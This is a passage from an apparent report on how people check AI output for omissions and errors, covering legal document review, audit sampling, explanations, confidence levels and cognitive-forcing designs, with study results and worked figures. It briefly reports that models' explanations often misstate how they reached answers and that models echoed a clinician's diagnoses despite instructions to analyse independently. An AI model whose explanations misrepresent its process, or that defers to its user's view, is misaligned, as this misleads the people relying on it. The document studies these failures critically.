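The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each with one version that included a certain fact and one that left it out. Given a random summary of each type, the method ranked the one with the omission as more suspicious 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. But it also reacted to rewording that didn't change the meaning, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to between 59% and 62%. The researchers tested only small models, and larger ones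 might do better. Even then, someone would have to tell the software which fact to look for.

### Using a checklist of required elements

When every document of a certain type needs the same elements, people can list them in advance. The Default Assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for debt cases uses a list that legal experts, judges and court attorneys revised several times. One requirement is that the complaint give the debtor's last known address. If the address is missing, a free-form summary might not mention that, but the checklist has a row for the address that the reviewer has to fill in.

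Students who had the checklist but no AI rejected 8 of the 11 filings with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had caught none of the serious defects in the researchers' sample. The checklist may partly explain why the students did better, but they also had more time per case.

A requirement can be hard to check even when it has its own row. Students missed three of the six defects in the record of who had owned the debt, both with and without the AI. A checklist also covers only the problems its writers anticipated. In a negligence case, it could show that a memo never discusses whether the defendant caused the harm, but not that a memo's discussion of causation omits the controlling precedent.

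Someone also has to keep the list up to date. The court's list reflects the requirements as of September 2025, and several of its judges were already considering a stricter approach to hearsay evidence. Worledge and colleagues worry that courts may find it harder to change their practice once they depend on complex software.

### Sampling the documents a tool set aside

In American civil litigation, each side can ask the other for relevant documents, and finding them can mean searching a huge number of emails. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from these labels to rank the rest. The lawyers read from the top, and the software can use their decisions to improve the ranking. Eventually they stop and set the remaining documents aside.

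Williams notes that the collection is fixed, so lawyers can measure *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. They can estimate it with an *elusion test*, which checks a random sample of the discarded documents for relevant ones.

Suppose a review finds 8,000 relevant documents and discards 90,000. A lawyer reads a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and finds 6 that are relevant. The elusion rate is

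6 ÷ 1,500 = 0.4%

If the same rate applies to the whole discarded pile, the review missed about 0.004 × 90,000 = 360 relevant documents. Recall is then

8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 360) = 95.7%

These figures are uncertain because they depend on only six documents. The table shows the 95% confidence interval, using the exact binomial method.

| | If few were missed | Best estimate | If many were missed |
|---|---|---|---|
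| Elusion rate | 0.15% | 0.40% | 0.87% |
| Relevant documents missed | 130 | 360 | 780 |
| Recall | 98% | 96% | 91% |

A lawyer who needs to show that her review found at least 95% of the relevant documents can't do so with this sample, even though her best estimate is 96%. If she read another 4,500 discarded documents, for a total of 6,000, and found 24 relevant ones in all, the interval for recall would narrow to between 94% and 97%, which still extends below 95%.

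A low elusion rate doesn't prove that a review was thorough. If the review had found only 360 relevant documents instead of 8,000, an elusion rate of 0.4% would mean that it had missed half of the relevant documents. The estimate also depends on the lawyer recognising relevant documents. If she recognises only three in four, the six she found suggest that the sample contained eight, and the estimate rises from 360 missed documents to 480.

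The test counts every document equally, although one email may decide the case. The lawyer should therefore look for what the six documents have in common. If they all use a code name for a project, she can search for that name and then test a fresh sample.

### Why sampling can't clear a single memo

An elusion test samples the documents that a review discarded, but an AI-written legal memo has no set of discarded documents. The nearest equivalent is every decision the memo could have cited but didn't. If a database contains 90,000 such decisions and one is a controlling precedent, a random sample of 1,500 has a 1.7% chance of including it. In document review, missing one of more than 8,000 relevant documents barely changes recall, but a memo that misses the controlling precedent may be useless. The memo may also omit an argument that isn't in any single document, which no sample of decisions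 would reveal.

Williams concludes that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document, because it is one particular piece of writing and not a sample from a larger set. This is right about a single research memo, but a firm could give a tool 200 research questions with known controlling cases and count how many of those cases it misses. The firm could then estimate how often the tool misses controlling cases on similar questions, though it still wouldn't know whether a particular memo leaves one out.

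A deposition summary is easier to check by sampling than a research memo because the transcript is a fixed source. A lawyer can read randomly chosen pages and look for important facts missing from the summary, although she could still miss a crucial remark that appears only once.

### Tracing and vouching

Auditors use separate tests for invented entries and missing ones. In *vouching*, an auditor picks an entry in the ledger, the company's record of its transactions, and looks for the invoice or delivery record behind it. This tests existence, or whether the recorded transaction happened. In *tracing*, the auditor picks a source document and looks for the matching ledger entry. This tests completeness, or whether the company recorded everything it should have.

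Suppose a company received 500 deliveries in December but recorded only 480 of them, which makes its debts look smaller than they are. An auditor could find a supporting document for all 480 entries and still not discover the 20 unrecorded deliveries. If she instead traced 50 randomly chosen delivery records to the ledger, she would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20.

Source links support only vouching, because they lead from the output back to the source. However well they work, they can't show that the output is complete. The deposition prototype supports tracing, because it takes facts from the transcript and checks whether they appear in the summary.

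Tracing works best when the starting list is independent of the record being tested. An auditor would rather get delivery records from the warehouse than from the bookkeeper who wrote the ledger. Similarly, a list of facts is a weaker check on a summary when the same language model wrote both.

A lawyer can also check a research memo for omissions, even without a complete list of relevant law. She could take ten authorities from a legal textbook or the opponent's brief and check whether the memo deals with each one. If it omits two that matter, she needs to search again. If it covers all ten, she has learned less, because textbook authorities are probably also the easiest for the tool to find.

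## Giving reasons and stating confidence

A tool can also explain its answer or show a confidence level. Designers hope this will help people accept good answers and question weak ones. But a tool can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, or show 99% confidence in it.

### Explanations that persuade

If an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, an explanation can improve their results simply by persuading them to agree with it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by choosing questions that people and the AI got right about equally often. Some participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, and the AI was right on 84% of each set. Others answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65%.

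About 100 online workers did each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence level, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the screen highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. For the logic questions, the researchers shortened explanations from a test preparation book to one or two sentences. The book explained only the right answers, so the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same style.

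People who saw the AI's answer and confidence level judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The explanations did change people's decisions. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make participants wary.

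Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was below its median. People agreed with the AI less often on these questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The added evidence may have given them more reason to doubt the AI without helping them tell when it was wrong.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

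Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make the AI's answer much easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people compare the effort and benefits of accepting the answer with those of engaging with the task, either by checking the answer or by working it out themselves. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no more reason to check the answer than they would without it.

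The researchers tested this account with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits was the real one, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In some versions, the screen also showed the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

| Participants | What the researchers varied | Effect on overreliance |
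|---|---|---|
| 340 | Maze size, and whether the screen highlighted the route | Highlighting reduced it in the largest mazes but not in small or medium ones |
| 340 | Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right") | Higher with written directions |
| 286 | How obvious the mistake was | Zero when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 114 | Payment of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | Lower with the higher payment |

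The first three experiments share many of their participants, and only 15 people saw the blue route. In a fifth experiment, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to follow and when the mazes were harder.

The written directions described the same route as the highlighting but did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. A legal tool could fail in the same way if it gave a lawyer three paragraphs of accurate reasoning that she had to check against a long contract line by line.

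As a rough calculation, suppose a lawyer thinks one answer in 20 is wrong, and an error she misses will take up four hours of her time later. A check that catches every error saves her an average of 0.05 × 240 = 12 minutes, so a 5-minute check is worth doing but a 20-minute one is not. If the tool improves until only one answer in 100 is wrong, the check saves only 2.4 minutes on average, and even 5 minutes is too long. As tools improve, designers need to make checking faster if they want people to keep doing it.

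The calculation counts only the lawyer's own loss. Her client may lose far more, which is one reason professional rules require her to check even when checking doesn't save her time.

### Whether the reader can verify the answer

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on Bansal and colleagues' study, generalize the same idea in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

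Fok and Weld compiled results for 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation helped people verify the AI's answer, and the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three, it did, but people did equally well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence level. All 29 results appear to fit the theory that explanations help only when they help people verify the answer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves and probably already knew the results.

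Two of their examples use highlighted text to support an answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted article confirms that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

An explanation may also need to cover the answers that the AI rejected. Fok and Weld imagine a person looking for the nearest of three exits from a maze. A route to the AI's chosen exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, so the person needs to see all three routes. A tool that recommends the strongest of three arguments to a lawyer would likewise have to show the evidence for each.

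A bad explanation can also make people doubt a correct answer. If the AI gives the right diagnosis for a silly reason, the doctor may reject it. Even if she suspects the diagnosis is right, she still has to work it out herself, so the explanation saves her no time.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and source links separately. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw a prepared chatbot answer to each question, and half of these answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the chatbot gave a supporting paragraph, three links to relevant web pages, both or neither.

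The first two rows of the table come from the experiment. The last two are estimates of how often people would be right overall with a less accurate and a more accurate chatbot, assuming they behaved the same way with both.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
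| **Correct overall if the AI is right half the time** | **44.5%** | **47.7%** | **52.6%** | **51.5%** |
| **Correct overall if the AI is right 90% of the time** | **62.7%** | **72.1%** | **69.2%** | **74.2%** |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. With the less accurate chatbot, sources alone give the best overall result. With the more accurate one, people do better with both explanations and sources, because they gain more from accepting right answers than they lose from accepting wrong ones. But providing both would also raise overreliance from 68.2% to 76.9%, which could outweigh the benefit if each wrong answer does serious harm.

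Explanations also made people more confident in wrong answers. Their average confidence in their final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports another experiment, in which explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't. Careful people may be more likely both to open sources and to answer correctly, so opening sources may not have caused the whole difference. Even the full difference is modest for sources that mostly contained accurate information.

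In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT while saying their thoughts aloud to a researcher. They opened sources more often than people in the experiment did (63.8% compared with 25.8%). A firm that watches a few lawyers try a new tool may therefore overestimate how often they will follow its links when nobody is watching.

Contradictions inside an explanation helped people notice errors. The wrong answer to the question about Brazil was yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could look for contradictions and highlight them. However, only three explanations contained a contradiction, and all three were short and easy to follow. A contradiction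 between pages 4 and 31 of a memo would be much harder to notice.

### Doctors, auditors and lenders

Experiments with professionals provide little evidence that explanations protect them from wrong advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictitious patients. Five experts had rated each drug, so a choice could score 1, 0.5 or 0. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without AI, 0.384 with correct recommendations and 0.299 with incorrect ones. Only the drop with incorrect recommendations was statistically significant.

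Some recommendations came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the AI, some with prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia, and some with an empty explanation that the AI had used the patient's diagnostic codes. Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when an incorrect recommendation came with the facts. That was significantly worse than working without AI, but not significantly worse than an incorrect recommendation with no explanation (0.298). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that explanations didn't help than that they lowered scores.

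The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. The simulated AI would have scored 0.667 on its own. Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Those with greater familiarity also tended to score lower.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on explanations that could have exposed a faulty model. In it, 457 hospital clinicians reviewed fictitious cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw predictions from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

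| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images clearly showed the biased models using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could have been due to chance. The experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it makes full protection very unlikely.

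Fok and Weld had expected a clear flaw of this kind, such as a lung cancer model that focuses on something outside the lung, to raise a doctor's suspicions. But the image only helps the doctor recognise what the model is using. She still has to realise that it is irrelevant and make the diagnosis herself.

Explanations of images don't seem to add much when the AI is mostly right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports a more favourable result for experts who used heatmaps in real job tasks. A heatmap could make checking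 quicker if it points to a defect that the expert can recognise on sight.

The amount of detail in an explanation may affect how auditors judge AI output. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that an auditor who receives only a brief outline of a specialist's work has little to evaluate, so she relies on simple cues. With a more specific explanation, they argue, she can judge the evidence on its merits. If they are right, more specific explanations could make auditors less likely to discount evidence because it came from an AI. This prediction comes from psychological theory. A longer explanation could also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

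People may choose not to see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendations. But when their pay depended on borrowers repaying, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate. If an explanation contains something the user needs to know, designers should hesitate to put it behind an optional button.

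### A model's written reasoning

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any answer. To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was. It wrote a supporting paragraph for each, and only three of the 12 paragraphs supporting wrong answers contained contradictions.

The explanation a model gives for its answer is an argument for that answer and doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it, even if it is set out in numbered steps. Kim and colleagues point to research showing that models' explanations often don't reflect their actual process, and users can't detect this from the text. Nine of the 16 participants in their think-aloud study still took ChatGPT's responses as a reasonably accurate account of how it had worked. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly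 disagreed.

Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, being able to verify the model's answer matters more than knowing what led the model to it. Suppose a model recommends settling a lawsuit and explains that the main witness contradicted herself on pages 12 and 80 of her deposition. The lawyer can read both pages and decide how damaging the contradiction is, regardless of why the model recommended settling. But she can't conclude from the explanation that the model would have recommended going to trial if the witness had been consistent. Someone deciding whether the tool treats clients fairly, or where it is likely to fail, does need to know what drives its answers. They should test that by changing the facts and comparing the results.

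### What a confidence level means

A tool's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the tool is right. Of 100 answers marked 90% sure, about 90 should be right. If only 70 are right, the tool is overconfident.

A tool's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still not help a reviewer decide which answers to check. Suppose two tools each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. The first marks every answer 90% sure, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. The second marks 80 answers 99% sure and gets 79 of them right, and marks 20 answers 55% sure and gets 11 right. Nine of its ten errors are among the 20 doubtful answers, so a reviewer with limited time can check those first.

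In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI made one mistake on the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident and seven on the other 25. This may be why people did well with only the answer and the confidence level. But no group saw answers without confidence levels, so the experiment can't show how much the confidence levels helped.

The model's original scores were poorly calibrated, and the researchers corrected them using reviews with known answers. For example, if a model is right on only 80% of the answers it scores at 95%, the software can display 80% instead. This correction makes the scores more accurate, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It may also stop working when the type of question changes. A firm that corrected a tool's scores on contract questions would need to test them again before using the tool for tax advice.

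Such a test needs a fairly large sample. If 90 of 100 answers marked 90% sure are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still runs from about 82% to 95%.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), when the AI showed high confidence, people relied on it more and found the task less demanding. That helps if high-confidence answers are usually right, but otherwise it encourages people to be less careful with answers that may be wrong.

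*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a preprint, reports that language models gave wrong legal verdicts with near-maximum confidence. A lawyer who used those confidence scores to decide what to review would skip some of the errors that most needed checking. One preprint can't establish how every current model performs, but it is a good reason to test a legal tool's stated confidence before displaying it.

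The preprint also reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. Coming across fabrications may have led students to check more, but students who check more will also find more fabrications.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score can't establish that a particular answer is right, because it describes a group of answers. For this reason, Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on how each answer turns out. They argue that if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. This is a fair way to judge one person's decision, but an organisation still has to count the errors that get through, because a client can lose a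 case even when her lawyer's reliance on the AI was reasonable.

### Numbers, hedges and flags

A tool can express doubt as a number, in words such as "probably", or by marking the passages it is least sure of. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier experiments with verbal hedges and highlighted passages showed that some types help and others don't.

Confidence is easiest to test when the tool states it as a percentage, because a firm can compare that figure with how often the answers turn out to be right. But a percentage can also mislead, since "87%" looks like a measurement even if the model only wrote it as part of its answer. Hedges are less precise, and one lawyer may take "probably" to mean 60% while another takes it to mean 90%. If a tool hedges every sentence, readers soon can't use the hedges to tell which claims are less certain.

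Flags help reviewers decide where to look, which matters more as documents get longer. Suppose a memo contains 20 citations, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Showing "67% confident" at the top of the memo would be accurate but leave the lawyer to check everything. If the two or three weakest citations were flagged, she could start with those, provided that errors are more common there. But unflagged text could then look safer than it is, and flags can't mark an argument that the memo leaves out.

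Explaining an AI's uncertainty may have little effect on people's confidence or reliance on the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict and with no explanation. The three groups did not differ in how confident they were or how much they said they relied on the AI. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, whichever explanation they saw.

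A confidence level can come from models other than the one that wrote the answer. The traffic light in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, for example, used ratings by other models. Separate models may make the same mistake, so their agreement needs the same testing as a model's own confidence.

### Choosing what to show

A reason is most useful when it contains something the reader can check quickly, such as a quoted clause, a calculation or a finding visible on a scan. The Default Assistant does this by quoting the filing beneath its one-sentence explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations so that readers see the evidence first. If a tool can offer only an argument, the designer should first test whether showing it leads users to accept more wrong answers.

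Confidence levels make sense for large sets of similar items whose answers someone can later confirm. An accountant sorting 2,000 transactions could start with the 100 that have the lowest confidence levels, then check a sample of the rest to see whether high-confidence transactions need less attention. A lawyer can't use confidence levels to skip reading the cases she cites, because she has a duty to read them whatever the confidence level.

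Reasons and confidence are both worth showing when they give the reviewer different information. If software extracts a payment date from a blurred scan, it can highlight the line the date came from and warn that the digits were hard to read, so the reviewer knows where to look and that she should check the original closely.

For some questions, such as whether a jury will believe a witness, a tool can't offer a verifiable reason or a tested confidence level. Adding a persuasive paragraph or an untested percentage would make its answer look better supported than it is, but leaving them out would still give the lawyer a prediction she can't evaluate. The designer could have the tool find the relevant testimony and leave the prediction to her. Withholding advice may also be better when a normally reliable model is unsure about a particular case. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists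 did worse with the AI's predictions than without them when the AI was uncertain.

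## Prompts and delays before acceptance

Source links, reasons and confidence levels only help people who look at them, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source. Designers can also make people think before they accept the AI's answer, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*.

The idea of interrupting a decision comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses result from biased reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. Medical schools can teach doctors about these biases, and hospitals can interrupt their work with a checklist or a *diagnostic time-out*, in which the doctor stops to consider what else might explain the symptoms. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite evidence that interruptions at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching does. They applied the idea to AI because they suspected that people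 rarely evaluate each explanation the AI gives, and instead form a general impression of how good it is.

### Five forms of forcing

| Form | What a lawyer would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Record her own view of a clause, then see the AI's | She does the task by hand, so the AI saves little time |
| Asking for advice | Press a button to see the AI's view | She may never press it |
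| Waiting | Sit through a delay before the advice appears | The delay gives her no new evidence |
| Objecting | Write why the advice might be wrong | She can write anything to get past the step |
| Confirming each item | Tick every citation before filing | She can tick without reading |

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer suits short judgments, such as whether a case supports a sentence. It makes little sense for drafting, because a lawyer who has already written her own brief no longer needs the AI's. Delays also add up. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 30 citations takes 15 minutes, enough time to check several of them.

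### Replacing an ingredient

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three forms on 199 online workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

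Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these were also warned when the AI was uncertain. In the three forcing designs, participants had to press a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The results of these three designs did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

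| Share who removed the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. But people using the AI still did much worse on those questions than people without it, and forcing did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

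The table implies that forcing also made people use correct advice a little less. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so accuracy on those must have been about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. By these rough estimates, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 points when the AI was right. With a tool that is wrong only 5% of the time, the gain would be 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 points and the loss 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible when the error is an invented case in a brief but not when it is a clumsy sentence.

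### Who benefits and who objects

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. They were slightly less keen to use them, but that difference was not significant. But people who liked or trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A firm that chooses the version of a tool its lawyers like best could therefore choose the one that lets more errors through.

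Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing mainly helped people who scored high on it. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who got both ingredients right from 2% to 11%. The rise among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, could have been due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers, so the evidence for unequal benefits is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. High scorers also trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while low scorers trusted both equally.

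Choosing ingredients is very different from professional work, and forcing steps don't always reduce overreliance when the questions are more serious. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

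### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways of making people more careful with advice from a language model. They asked 400 American online workers to answer two logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate from two photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and then answered again.

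One group saw only the AI's advice. A second also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw the advice with highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw the argument without the answer, so they had to work out what the AI was recommending.

The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. On the jar questions, advice is good if it is closer to the truth than the person's own number, and any move towards the advice counts as following it. Asterisks mark significant differences from plain advice.

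| | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: resisted bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62%* | 93% | 23% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 63%* | 67%* | 43%* |

Withholding the answer reduced overreliance but caused underreliance on the jar questions, where people had to finish a calculation to learn what the AI recommended. Many apparently decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort. If reliance is defined as adopting the AI's number almost exactly, highlighting also caused underreliance, and the use of good advice fell from 47% to 30%.

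Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice, and only on the logic questions. This is weak evidence for disclaimers. Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, so one result with a *p*-value of 0.04 would not be surprising even if none of the interventions worked. The study also had only two logic questions, and the researchers expect people to stop noticing a fixed disclaimer over time.

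The plain-advice group answered before seeing the AI's answer, yet followed bad advice on the logic questions more than half the time. Participants found these questions hard, and their first answers were right only 36% of the time. Deciding first therefore offers limited protection to people who find a task hard.

### Questioning an AI's plan

Many newer tools show the finished work along with an *execution plan*, a list of the steps the AI proposes to take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that make people question the plan. 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft.

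One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only pressed "Proceed". The researchers checked whether each person had identified the planted error in their written feedback, or had correctly reported that there was none.

The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues doesn't show that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance more than no prompt, because the difference from the control group was not significant. Asking about assumptions did significantly better only than asking about a failed step, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it reduced overreliance most effectively.

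The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, ranks the four conditions in the exact reverse order of the unadjusted results. It estimates accuracy at 33% with the question about assumptions, 42% with both questions, 52% in the control group and 58% with the question about a failed step. The model also reverses which tasks were easier, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The paper nevertheless describes the two sets of results as consistent. Until the researchers resolve the contradiction, the study is not a sound basis for choosing a prompt.

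Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but combining them did not significantly reduce overreliance either. Ghosh and colleagues also say that Buçinca and colleagues showed people rely less on AI when they have to consider why it might be wrong. None of the designs in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment asked people to do this, so there is less evidence for having people write objections than the claim suggests.

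### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested when to show AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease in the chest. Some saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray. Others recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment, and could then revise their diagnosis.

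Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised their diagnoses when the AI disagreed, and they rated its advice as less useful. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This fits the idea that professionals give advice too little weight when they already have their own answer.

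The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its assessment immediately could have improved a lot by following it. They improved only slightly because they also followed its mistakes. Radiologists relied on the AI too much more often when they saw its advice first, and too little more often when they decided first. The order made little difference for findings that threatened the animal's life, perhaps because radiologists examined those carefully in either case.

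In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists took no longer overall when they decided before seeing the AI's output. This may not hold for lawyers, because a radiologist has to look at the whole X-ray anyway, while a lawyer given a finished draft might otherwise skip the research. The study used X-rays on which experts had often disagreed, so the effect of deciding first could be smaller on routine cases.

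A professional's first judgment is most useful as a check on the AI if the AI doesn't see it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave language models 61 published medical cases, with and without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. Although they told the models to do their own analysis, the share of responses with at least three diagnoses on the clinician's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5% when the models saw the list.

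When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. If a doctor shares her suspicion and the AI agrees, it may only be repeating her opinion. A tool that asks for the doctor's view first should not give it to the model until the model has answered.

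Deciding first can also help with omissions, if a lawyer lists the authorities she expects to see before she opens an AI-written memo.

### What happened with hospital alerts

Hospitals have used software that interrupts professionals for years. When a doctor orders a drug, the system may warn that the drug interacts with another or that the dose is too high, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. Numerous studies had found that clinicians often override these warnings, so Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

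In one emergency department, doctors overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*. They overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Senior doctors overrode 56% of alerts, and residents overrode 64%. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports an override rate of 78.2% for alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and cites earlier studies with rates from 40% to over 80%.

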